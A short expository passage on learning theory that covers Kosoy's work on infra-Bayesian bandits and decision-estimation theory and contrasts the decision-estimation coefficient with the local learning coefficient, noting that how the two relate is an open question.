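Kosoy announced work on linear infra-Bayesian bandits in May 2024 and on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025. Bandits are problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Decision-estimation theory relates an agent's loss of reward to the information it gains. Elliott and colleagues note that the standard decision-estimation coefficient measures a class of functions, whereas the LLC measures the neighborhood of one point. They add that the structure of the decision-estimation coefficient also permits estimates near a point. Nobody seems to have worked out how the two coefficients relate, even for ordinary reinforcement learning with a single environment.
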